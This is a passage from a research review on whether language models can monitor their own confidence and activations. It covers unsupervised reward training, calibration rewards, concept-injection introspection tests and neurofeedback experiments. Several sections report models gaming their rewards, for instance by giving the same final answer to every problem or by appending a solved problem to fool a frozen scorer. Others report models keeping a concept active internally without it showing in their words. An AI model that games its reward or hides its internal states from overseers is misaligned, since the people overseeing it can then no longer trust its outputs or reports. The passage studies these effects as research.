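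Rewarding self-certainty produced most of the gain on maths that rewarding correct answers did, and a larger gain on code. Random rewards made the model much worse, so not just any reinforcement learning produces these gains. But the advantage on code is fragile. When Zhao and colleagues removed the penalty for drifting from the original model, the code score fell to 8.1%, below the original model's. For models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the two methods scored within a point of each other on the same test.

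It is also unclear how much maths these models learned. The score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on school maths rose from 0.2% to 71.1% after training without being given any answers. Before training, it replied to chat prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of the gain must come from replying coherently.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Lunch* by counting right answers separately from correctly formatted ones. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same problems with certainty rewards. On 500 test problems, the number of answers both right and correctly formatted rose from 260 to 288 after 20 training steps, then fell to 261 after 40. The number of right answers in any format went from 291 to 289 to 261. (Their text gives 235 for the last figure, but the component counts in their table add up to 261.) So the early gain came entirely from better formatting, and the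 later loss came from fewer right answers. Models that already followed instructions well gained little. Training with an answer key also fixes formatting, so matching it early on with certainty rewards is less impressive than it sounds.

Over the same 40 steps, words such as "but" and "wait" became less than half as common. Zhang and colleagues think the model became overconfident and stopped exploring alternatives. This is plausible, but the evidence is only a correlation. Qwen2.5-Math, which had much more mathematical training, kept improving.

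### Collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded agreement instead of certainty. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. At its peak, this training roughly doubled accuracy on three competitions the model hadn't trained on. With two of the three training sets, it worked about as well as training with rewards based on an answer key. With the third, DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

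The reward rose sharply as accuracy fell, because the model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a case in which Qwen2.5-3B still reasoned sensibly. It correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel. But it gave 0 as its final answer to both problems and earned the full reward, because all its other attempts at them also ended in 0.

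*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared five such rewards on Qwen3-1.7B under varied training settings. Nearly every combination eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. The type of failure depended on the reward. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens favors short answers, so the answers shrank. Rewarding low average entropy favors predictable text, so the model repeated itself. The model degraded most slowly when the reward was self-certainty or agreement.

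All these experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Larger models might take longer to collapse, but the cause isn't specific to small models.

### Why a rewarded signal stops tracking correctness

A model can become more certain by solving problems better or by becoming more certain regardless, and the reward is the same either way. He and colleagues work this out for agreement. Suppose a model answers "Almaty" in 40% of its attempts at the Kazakhstan question and "Astana" in 35%. Almaty is the most common answer, so it earns the reward. If *p* is the share of attempts giving the most common answer, a full update raises it to

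*p*′ = *p*e<sup>1/β</sup> / (*p*e<sup>1/β</sup> + 1 − *p*),

where β sets how strongly training resists change. With β = 1, three updates take Almaty from 40% to 64%, 83% and 93%, and leave Astana with 4%. Actual training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. If Astana had started with the 40%, the same process would have taught the model the right answer.

He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for certainty. Its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training mostly reinforced the answer the model had started with.

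Agreement is informative at the start of training because attempts agree more on questions the model gets right. Once all attempts agree on every question, right and wrong answers have the same score, and the AUROC is 0.5. This doesn't happen immediately. After Zhao and colleagues' relatively short training, self-certainty had risen for both right and wrong answers, but it separated them better than it did in the model trained with an answer key.

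The Almaty example explains why a model gets stuck on its most likely answer to each question, but not why it would answer 0 to all of them. The number of training problems seems to matter. He et al. trained on sets of different sizes for 600 steps each. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation. Suppose the answer to each problem depends partly on its own parameter and partly on one that all problems share, such as a general preference for answering 0. With *N* problems, each individual parameter gets 1/*N* of the training, but every problem trains the shared one. Adding problems therefore gives the shared preference more time to grow before the individual answers settle.

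In Ding's simplest version, each problem has two possible answers and the model makes three attempts at it. If the model initially gives its preferred answer with probability *p*, collapse begins at roughly

*N* = 2.6 / (λ² log[0.096/*F*]),  *F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1),

where λ is the strength of the shared parameter's influence and the 2.6 comes from simulations. With λ = 0.1, a model that starts at 62% collapses with about 500 problems, and one that starts at 70% needs about 1,900. Above 79%, it never collapses in this version. Less certain models are therefore more vulnerable.

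Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, and found that removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but predictions for individual runs were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. Nobody can yet use this method to calculate a safe number of problems for a real language model.

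Wrong majority answers also contribute to collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the accuracy of the majority answers fell steadily before the model's performance did, and excluding the wrong ones stabilised training. But wrong answers aren't enough to cause collapse. A model that He and colleagues trained on 32 problems, nearly all with wrong majority answers, still improved on two competitions.

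### Stopping in time, or checking instead

Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so an answer key for 1% of the training problems was enough to tell when to stop training. Training only on the third of DAPO problems on which the model's attempts agreed most also delayed collapse, and required no answer key. *Co-rewarding* (2025) kept training stable on two maths datasets by also using rephrased versions of the questions.

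Another remedy was to take the majority answers from the original model and keep them fixed during training. But when Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to score self-certainty, the model in training learned to append an already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score and ruined its accuracy. Updating the scorer along with the model prevented this. The two results are compatible because extra text can't make a wrong answer match a fixed list, but it can raise the score from a frozen scorer, which rates whatever the model writes.

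He and colleagues had more success rewarding a model for passing its own checks. In the puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and checking a solution takes only arithmetic. Two Qwen3 models improved much more when they were rewarded for solutions they judged correct than when they were rewarded for certainty. The judgments became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, but then recovered. This works because checking a solution is easier than finding one, as with the SAT problems in Stav's experiments.

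### Teaching a model to report its confidence

With an answer key, a lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model knows, and a confident error costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this by having the model state a confidence *q* after its answer and subtracting a squared error:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 0.9 earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A wrong answer at 0.9 earns −0.81, and a wrong answer at 0.2 earns −0.04.

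If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero when *q* = *p* and negative otherwise, so the model earns the most on average by reporting the true probability. At *p* = 0.40, an accurate report earns 0.16 on average, while claiming 0.90 earns −0.09. An accurate report earns *p*² on average, which increases with *p*, so the model also earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right.

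Changing the reward can easily remove the second property. If the reward only penalized squared error, a model could score perfectly by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared one, the absurd answer can also score higher than an honest one. At *p* = 0.40, an honest answer would have an average reward of 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27, while the absurd answer would have a reward of 0.

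Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions about short passages. They tested it on more HotpotQA questions and on six unfamiliar question sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
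| Same, with a separate model rating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Rewarded for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy and greatly improved the model's confidence reports. The ECE of 0.03 is less impressive than it looks, because a model that stated 62% every time would do even better. That model's Brier score would be 0.235, not much worse than the trained model's 0.21. The AUROC of 0.69 is better evidence that the model learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. But in the model rewarded only for right answers, the average probability of the answer tokens reached an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA.

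### Does the skill carry over to new tasks?

The model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well on the unfamiliar sets, with an AUROC of 0.68, but its calibration did not carry over. This makes sense if the model learned some general signs of a doubtful answer but could not estimate how often it would be right on a new kind of question.

Training on maths carried over less well. The AUROC was 0.67 on maths and 0.60 on unfamiliar sets, where the ECE was 0.25. A variant that first learned from written examples of uncertainty analysis reached an AUROC of 0.66 on the unfamiliar sets, but its accuracy there was 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

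The trained model writes an analysis of its doubts before stating its confidence, and Damani and colleagues tested how much this contributes. Without the analysis, the ECE on unfamiliar sets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. When the model rewarded only for right answers was asked to write such an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.46 to 0.39. So most of the improvement comes from the training rather than the analysis. The trained model was still somewhat overconfident. On unfamiliar questions with only one right answer, its confidence in its different answers often added up to more than 100%.

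Cacioli's Gemma 3 4B, which learned from examples to state its confidence, also shows partial transfer. After training on trivia, its AUROC was 0.77 on new trivia questions and rose from 0.54 to 0.62 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. It was badly calibrated even on trivia, where its answers were right 77% of the time when it stated 95% confidence and 22% of the time when it stated 5%.

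Steyvers and Peters, whom Liu and colleagues cite, argue that models may differ from people in how much training improves metacognition and in whether the resulting skill is general or task-specific. The results here fall between a general skill and a task-specific one. They come from small models answering short questions, so they are limited evidence of how trained confidence would carry over to an agent's work.

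### Do better reports lead to better decisions?

Outside software can immediately use better confidence reports. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted the votes by stated confidence, accuracy was higher than with an unweighted vote. This result doesn't show whether the model itself makes better choices, for example about when to decline.

The reward gives a model no reason to decline. A model that answers and accurately reports its probability *p* of being correct earns *p*² on average, while declining would count as a wrong answer and earn at most zero. The model should therefore answer every question and report low confidence when it is unsure. If declining earned 0.16 instead, it would be the better choice whenever *p* was below 0.40. The evaluations didn't let the model decline either, because the software prompted it for an answer whenever it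 failed to give one.

Training a model only to answer correctly can harm both its confidence reports and its decisions. Such training raised the ECE on unfamiliar datasets from 0.40 to 0.46, and Damani and colleagues cite the AbstentionBench benchmark, where training for reasoning often made models worse at abstaining. Improving the reports may not improve the decisions, though. The model states its confidence after its answer, so the statement can't influence that answer, and training could make the stated confidence more accurate without changing anything else.

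There are some reasons to expect a wider effect. Kumaran found that stated confidence predicts when models decline to answer, so training might change a signal that both depend on. Cacioli's training also changed more than the reports, since it made the model less accurate on trivia. And models often follow a statement of doubt in their own text, even when it is uninformative, as in Saxena and Upadhyay's experiment, and a trained report would contain some information.

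An experiment could separate these possibilities by training a model only on its confidence reports, then giving it the option to decline, both with and without its stated confidence in the text. If its choices improved only when the number was present, training would have helped by producing a number the model can read and use. An improvement without the number would suggest that training had changed how the model uses the underlying signal.

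## Can a model notice when its activations have been changed?

Self-monitoring is hard to test using a model's confidence, because the difficulty of a question is often clear from its wording. Researchers can avoid this problem by altering a model's activations and asking the model whether anything has happened. They know exactly what they changed, and the text doesn't reveal the change.

### Concept injection

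Lindsey tested nine Claude models in this way. With "bread" as the concept, the experiment works as follows:

1. The model reads a request to talk about bread. Lindsey records its activations at one layer, on the last token before its reply, and subtracts the average for similar requests about other words. The difference is the direction for bread.
2. A new prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.
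3. On injection trials, Lindsey adds a multiple of the bread direction at the same layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. On control trials, Lindsey adds nothing.
4. Claude Sonnet 4 grades the reply. To succeed, the reply has to be coherent, report an injected thought, identify it as bread, and report it before mentioning bread.

These rules follow Lindsey's four criteria for introspection. A report is accurate if it names the right concept. The control trials test grounding, because they differ from the injection trials only in the model's activations. The rule about order tests internality, because a model that has just written "bread" for no reason could infer the injection from its own text. The last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the report to do more than put the state into words. The yes-or-no question addresses this, because an urge to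 say "bread" doesn't by itself produce a "yes".

Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model and the newest in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. None of Anthropic's publicly released models in the study reported an injection in 100 control trials. That result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below 20%.

The model failed to detect the injected concept in most trials, though the concept sometimes still affected its wording. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Detection depended on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

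### Is the model just more likely to say yes?

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. The strongest injection at the first layer raised the log-odds of "yes" over "no" by 3.19 when the model was asked about an injected thought, and by 3.22 when it was asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

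The model's apparent accuracy of 97% at that setting was therefore an artefact. Its answers were also never that accurate. The 97% was calculated after subtracting the average log-odds without an injection, which was −3.96. Without that subtraction, a shift of 3.19 would usually leave "no" ahead.

Results from larger models are harder to dismiss in this way. Lindsey injected the same concepts into Opus 4.1 while asking unrelated questions, and "yes" answers did not increase. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used stricter controls on Qwen3-235B, asking absurd questions framed like the injection prompt. Under a strong injection at layer 30, the model claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%, but it reported injected thoughts more often than either. At many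 other layers, it was just as likely to say that a *different* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Much of the raw detection rate can therefore come from a tendency to agree with this kind of prompt.

Geometric evidence also counts against the idea that injection simply pushes the model towards "yes". Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, took pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B usually detected and injected the difference between their vectors, in both directions. In 23% of the pairs, both directions triggered detection, which couldn't happen if detection depended on a single "yes" direction.

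A better solution is to drop the yes-or-no question. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama ten sentences, injected a concept into the activations for one of them, and asked which it was. Llama chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but its accuracy fell to chance for injections after layer 8. A general bias towards answering "yes" wouldn't help the model identify the right sentence. But the prompt told the model that one sentence contained an injection, so it only had to choose whichever stood out.

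### Whether something changed, and where

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, added the option to answer "none". Their prompt lists ten labelled tokens, and they inject a concept at one of them or nowhere. The model has to give the label of the altered position or say "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't draw on anything it has already written in its answer.

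| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection | Right position after a random injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% | 0% |

(The first two columns average over six ways of labelling the positions. The last used only digits in order.)

These figures come from favourable conditions. For each model, Zou and colleagues searched the vocabulary for the 300 concepts it located most accurately, then tested it on 100 of those. Performance also depended heavily on the labels. When the labels were shuffled digits, Llama reported an injection on 87% of the trials that had none.

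The injections were also three to six times the size of the activation they altered, and were made in the first four layers. That nearly overwrites the token, so a model might just be detecting an out-of-place word. To check, Zou and colleagues put the concept's word in the list and injected nothing. The models picked out that position at most 11% of the time.

Injecting random directions of the same size produced no more reports than injecting nothing. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models don't have a generic detector that responds to any large disturbance. The comparison is slightly uneven, because they chose concepts that were easy to locate but applied no such filter to the random directions. Lindsey did get reports from random directions in Opus 4.1, on 9 of 100 trials, but only at four times the usual strength. The evidence fits a detector that responds mainly to unexpected activity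 along directions the model normally uses.

### How the report is produced

Attention in each layer is divided among parallel units called heads. Zou and colleagues used patching to find two groups of heads that control the answer.

The first group, the gate heads, has 32 heads in the middle layers, or 3–4% of the total. When the researchers copied these heads' outputs from a run with an injection into a run without one, the model named a position more often. Copying in the other direction made it answer "none" more often. The second group, the router heads, has one or two heads in a later layer. Redirecting their attention to a different position tended to change which position the model named.

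The researchers then gave the two groups conflicting information. For example, in a run with no injection, they might replace the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at position 3 and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at position 7. The models named the position given to the router heads in 38–40% of such trials and the position given to the gate heads in 3–5%. But when the gate heads kept their no-injection outputs, giving the router heads a position didn't fully restore the reports. So the gate heads mostly determine whether the model reports a change, while the router heads mostly determine which position it names.

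This also helps explain why models detect some concepts more easily than others. The change that reached the gate heads was only 8–22% larger for easy concepts than for hard ones, but the queries, which determine what the heads attend to, responded to it 20–80% more strongly.

Macar and colleagues give a different account, based on Gemma 3 27B and Lindsey's original question. They broke down the activity of the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, into features. Some features, which they also call gates, promote the answer "No" and are most active when nothing unusual is happening. Hundreds of thousands of weaker features each respond to particular kinds of disturbance and suppress the gates. When the researchers returned the strongest gates to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Disabling any one layer's attention made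 little difference.

The two accounts probably differ because their tasks differ. Zou and colleagues alter one token and read the answer at a later one, so attention has to carry the information between them. In Lindsey's set-up, the injection continues through the answer, so the disturbance is already present there. Testing attention one layer at a time could also miss heads that compensate for one another. In both accounts, the model denies a disturbance by default, and evidence of one has to overcome that denial.

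That default comes from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues traced the change in OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published a checkpoint from each training stage. The model first distinguished trials with an injection from trials without one after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In a follow-up experiment, training on 5,000 such pairs raised the detection rate to 14 percentage points above the false-alarm rate, while training on only the preferred replies left the detection rate below the false-alarm rate.

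Post-training also seems to suppress true reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection of a weaker injection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* found something similar in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. The injection ended before the question was asked, and the model gave "yes" a probability of only 0.3%. Adding a document on how a model could access its earlier states raised this to 39.9%, with false alarms at 0.8%. When the researchers converted intermediate layers' activations into token probabilities, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60 of 64 and then fell sharply. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it didn't detect the injection. Prompting doesn't reliably help, though, because the same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75%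 to 38%.

### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Models are much worse at identifying an injected concept than at detecting that something was injected. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, Qwen3-235B detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 14% of the time. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". If the model had partial access to the injected concepts, its wrong guesses should have resembled them.

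Even correct answers may not reflect access to the model's internal state, because steering a model towards a concept makes it more likely to mention that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. In another of their experiments, putting the concept's word into the model's earlier reply raised correct naming by up to 18 percentage points and detection by up to 11, which suggests that the two abilities are at least partly separate.

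*Latent Introspection* provides some contrary evidence. After the injection had ended, the model chose from a list of nine concepts. With the most favourable of 24 prompts, its late layers identified "programming" almost every time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection could have made the matching option more probable without the model recognising anything.

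Their conclusion is compatible with the random-direction results. A detector can respond to some directions and not others without giving the model access to the content it would need for a report. If the model's detector works this way, its report that something has changed is more trustworthy than its description of the change.

### A changed state or an odd prompt?

Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish an injection into their activations from an odd prompt. In the "gaslight" condition, they tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept but don't change its activations.

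When the only choices were "injection" and "no injection", Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 11% of trials with a real injection, 49% of gaslight trials and 0% of control trials. Llama 3.1 8B reported one on 36% of real trials, 33% of gaslight trials and 20% of control trials.

When there are only two options, a model that calls a gaslight trial an injection isn't clearly wrong, because the researcher really has pushed a concept on it. Singh and colleagues therefore added "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. With one wording, on real injections, Llama 3.1 70B reported an injection 40% of the time and a manipulated prompt 38% of the time. On gaslight trials, it reported an injection 17% of the time and a manipulated prompt 28% of the time. Its answers differed between the two conditions, but it often mistook real injections for prompt manipulation. With another wording, it performed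 near chance.

*Latent Introspection* supports the same conclusion. Some of its prompts falsely stated that the researchers had retrained the model's weights instead of altering its activations. With the explanatory document, the model's accuracy was 84% under the false description and 70% under the true one, so it evidently wasn't identifying the kind of intervention.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal anomaly is already a form of introspective access. The text is the same with and without the injection, so the information can only come from the activations. They add that the gate heads can block a report even when the router heads have a position to supply, so the injection doesn't directly determine the answer.

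Singh and colleagues agree that concept injection satisfies privileged access by design, but object that introspection in the strong sense also requires second-order computation. The gate heads don't establish that, because a simple threshold could also block a report. But a signal that something is wrong inside the model is still a self-monitoring signal, even without second-order computation. The confusion between tampering and odd prompts matters more for how a model could use that signal. A model has reason to discount the text of a manipulative prompt, whereas tampering gives it reason to distrust its own conclusions. If it can't distinguish the two, it can't reliably choose the appropriate response.

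### From noticing to acting

Two of Lindsey's other experiments come closer to testing whether models use their self-monitoring signals. In the first, Claude read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. When Lindsey added the direction for "bread" to the activations at the sentence, before the forced reply, Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intended more often and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the same direction after the forced word did not have this effect, and injecting an unrelated concept beforehand had a weaker effect.

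Here, changing an internal state while keeping the text the same changed what the model did, without anyone asking it about injected thoughts. Lindsey interprets this as the model checking the word against its earlier intentions. A simpler possibility is that the injection made the sentence itself seem related to bread, so that the model, assessing the word afresh, would find it a natural response. Opus 4.1 could still copy out the sentence, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

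The second experiment tested whether models can control their activations. Lindsey asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and measured how closely their activations matched the direction for aquariums. The match was stronger when models were told to think about aquariums than when they were told not to, but it was usually above the baseline in both cases. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as an instruction. In Opus 4.1, the match faded before the final layer, so the concept was active without affecting the words. All the models could do this to some degree, including those that were poor at detecting injections. Lindsey acknowledges that this ability may not require any monitoring. The prompt mentions aquariums, and attention can carry the concept forward more or less strongly depending on the instruction.

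One might expect a model that reliably detects steering to resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to report injections and tested them on 121 new concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections after training, up from 8%, and named the concept 71% of the time. None of the models gave a false alarm. However, the skill was narrow. Gemma 2 9B detected almost no injections of directions computed by methods unlike the one used in training.

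They then steered five of the models towards a plausible wrong answer on 150 factual questions. All five gave the targeted wrong answer *more* often after the training. The increase ranged from 4 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B to 25 points for Gemma 2 9B, which went from 14% to 40%.

Part of the increase comes from how Rivera and Africa counted wrong answers. Under very strong steering, the original models often wrote nonsense, which didn't count as giving the wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave it. The training also badly damaged the models. Gemma's score on school maths fell from 83% to 13%, and Qwen 2.5 32B went from complying with 1% of harmful requests to 23% without any steering. The results show that training a model to report steering gave it no measurable protection but, given these problems, they don't show that noticing steering makes a model easier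 to steer.

The models could monitor their activations for injections but didn't use that information to control their answers. The training rewarded them for reporting an injection and never for answering correctly in spite of one, so it didn't encourage them to connect the two. Rivera and Africa suggest that the signal behind the report doesn't feed back into the computation that chooses the answer. Llama 3.3 70B did sometimes recover from off-topic steering, but in that case the problem was visible in the text it had already written. Rivera and Africa propose training models to answer correctly during an injection, but don't settle whether a model could learn to do that and still report the injection reliably.

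## Can a model report and shift its activations along a chosen direction?

Neurofeedback experiments study states that arise from ordinary text, unlike concept injection, which puts a model into a state that ordinary text would rarely produce. In human neurofeedback, people watch a score computed from their brain activity and try to change it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to language models.

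### From sentence to label

The sentences come from ETHICS, a collection of short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behavior. Li and colleagues gave each sentence a label in three steps:

1. The model processes the sentence, and software averages its activations at one layer over all the sentence's tokens.
2. The software projects this average onto a chosen direction, which gives a single number.
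3. If the number is above the median for these sentences, the label is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

If activations had only two dimensions, an average of (2, −1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) would give 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the median were 0.1, the label would be 1.

One direction is a probe trained to separate moral from immoral sentences. The others are principal components. The first is the direction along which activations vary most across sentences, the second captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Most of these components have no clear meaning.

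The prompt shows the model many labelled sentences and describes the label as a score of the activation of its "brain", without revealing the direction. There are three tasks:

- Reporting: the model sees a new sentence and gives its label.
- Explicit control: the model writes a new sentence that imitates label 0 or label 1.
- Implicit control: the model gets the same instruction, but the researchers fill in its reply with a random sentence from the collection. Only its activations can respond to the instruction.

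### Some directions are easier than others

In Llama 3.1 8B, reports became more accurate with more examples. They were most accurate for the morality direction, and more accurate for early components than for late ones. A classifier using the activations themselves was much more accurate than the reports.

Li and colleagues measured control with Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the average projection when the model imitates label 1 and the average when it imitates label 0, divided by the projections' standard deviation. At *d* = 0.5, a random run imitating label 1 would have a higher projection than a random run imitating label 0 about 64% of the time, assuming two bell curves of equal width. Control was again strongest for the morality direction and weakest for late components, and it generally grew with model size. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote its own sentences, it could push its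 activations further along the morality direction than ordinary sentences do. Implicit control was much weaker, and close to zero in early layers.

The researchers conclude that models can report and control only a small part of their activation space. They estimated the size of the controllable part by dividing each prompt's effect on its target direction by its average effect on all the components. The ratio was above 1 for components up to the 32nd and below 1 for the 128th and 512th, so they put the size between 32 and 128 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B's activations.

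This estimate is rough, partly because no components between the 32nd and the 128th were tested. A component can also have a ratio above 1 without the model aiming at it. If every prompt moved the early components strongly, whatever its target, those components would pass the test. Something like this may be happening, because prompts that targeted an early component usually moved it less than prompts that targeted other directions did.

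Poor reporting doesn't show that a model lacks access to a direction, either. A few hundred labels can't single out one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, so the model could have access to the right direction and still not work out that the labels refer to it.

### Reporting on conflicting beliefs

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used the reporting task to study a more complex state. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions that came with a false claim, such as that an encyclopedia lists New York as the capital of France. They call the representations of Paris and New York competing "beliefs", meaning only that they guide the model's response.

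Each belief's dominance is measured using activations recorded while the model reasons about the question. Each recorded activation replaces the "x" in a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", which the model then continues. The dominance of Paris is the share of inserted activations that lead the model to mention Paris. The difference in dominance between the two beliefs predicted the model's final answer in 90% of cases, compared with 73% for counting how often each name appeared in the reasoning.

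They then sorted the dominance values into low, medium and high, showed each model 30 labelled questions and asked it to label new ones. Accuracy was 42% to 54%, compared with 33% for random guessing. But the classes were uneven in size. The paper's figures for always naming the most common class imply that it covered about 56% of the questions in at least one of the four tests, so always naming it there would have been more accurate than any of the models. On macro-F1, a fairer measure because it weights the three classes equally, the models scored 0.40 to 0.46, compared with at most 0.33 for random guessing, so they had evidently learned a little about the labels.

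The models learned something closer to forecasting than to reading a current state. The researchers measured dominance while the model reasoned its way to an answer, but in the labelling task the model outputs only a digit, so it has to predict how strongly each belief would figure in reasoning it isn't doing.

A model could make such a forecast from patterns in the questions. To test this, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also had each model predict the other's labels, using 356 of 1,000 questions on which the two models' dominance values diverged. Both models predicted their own labels better. This is the study's best evidence of privileged access, because both models were given the same questions. But the advantage may come from each model's familiarity with the names involved, which doesn't require observing the conflict.

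Changing the activations also changed the reports. When the researchers injected the false belief while Gemma read the question, the share of "high" labels for that belief rose from 17% to 47%. Injecting an unrelated belief had little effect. They acknowledge that ordinary processing of the injected content could explain these results, without a separate monitoring process.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also looked for signs that a model uses the conflict between its beliefs. Llama followed instructions about whom to trust more closely when both beliefs were strong (high conflict). When told to trust the user, it gave the false answer in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict cases. When told to trust its own knowledge, it gave the false answer in 11% and 7%, respectively. Artificially strengthening both beliefs flipped a correct answer in 10.3% of attempts when the model was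 told to trust the user and 1.4% when it was told to trust its own knowledge. They infer that the model may track conflict and regulate its behavior accordingly. But a model told to trust the user is probably already closer to giving the false answer, so the same intervention would flip its answer more often even if nothing tracked the conflict.

### Can the text alone explain the reports?

Singh and colleagues repeated Li's reporting task with their shuffled-label control, which replaces the morality direction with an arbitrary one. Accuracy fell to near the majority baseline, the score a model would get by always giving the more common label. This happened with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and with a long-context version of Qwen 2.5 7B. The Qwen model's prompt had room for enough examples to determine the direction, so a lack of examples can't fully explain the drop.

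For the principal components, they used their other control, a classifier that takes only the input embeddings. On labels from the first component, this classifier matched or beat Llama's reports. The first component has no obvious meaning, but a sentence's words are evidently enough to predict which of the two labels the sentence gets.

They did the same for belief dominance. Their classifier received only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "New York", not the claim or the question.

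| Accuracy | Llama: true belief | Llama: false belief | Gemma: true belief | Gemma: false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own reports | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier with two names | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |

The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from 450 questions, while the models had 30 examples. The comparison shows that the names contain enough information to reach similar accuracies, but not that the models relied on the names.

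Models can learn to predict labels that researchers computed from their activations, but given this, accurate predictions are no longer evidence that the models read those activations. The predictions also fail the test that Song and colleagues proposed, because an outsider can predict the labels as accurately with far less computation.

Singh's classifiers don't explain each model's advantage in predicting its own labels. Embeddings could produce this advantage, because they differ between models and may reflect how often a name appeared in each model's training data. Training a classifier on each model's embeddings and testing it on both models' labels would show whether they do.

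Li and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. In their original paper, they say they do not claim that neurofeedback reveals abilities beyond those seen in ordinary learning from examples. They present neurofeedback as a way to specify exactly which internal quantity a model has to report or control.

### Control by choosing the words

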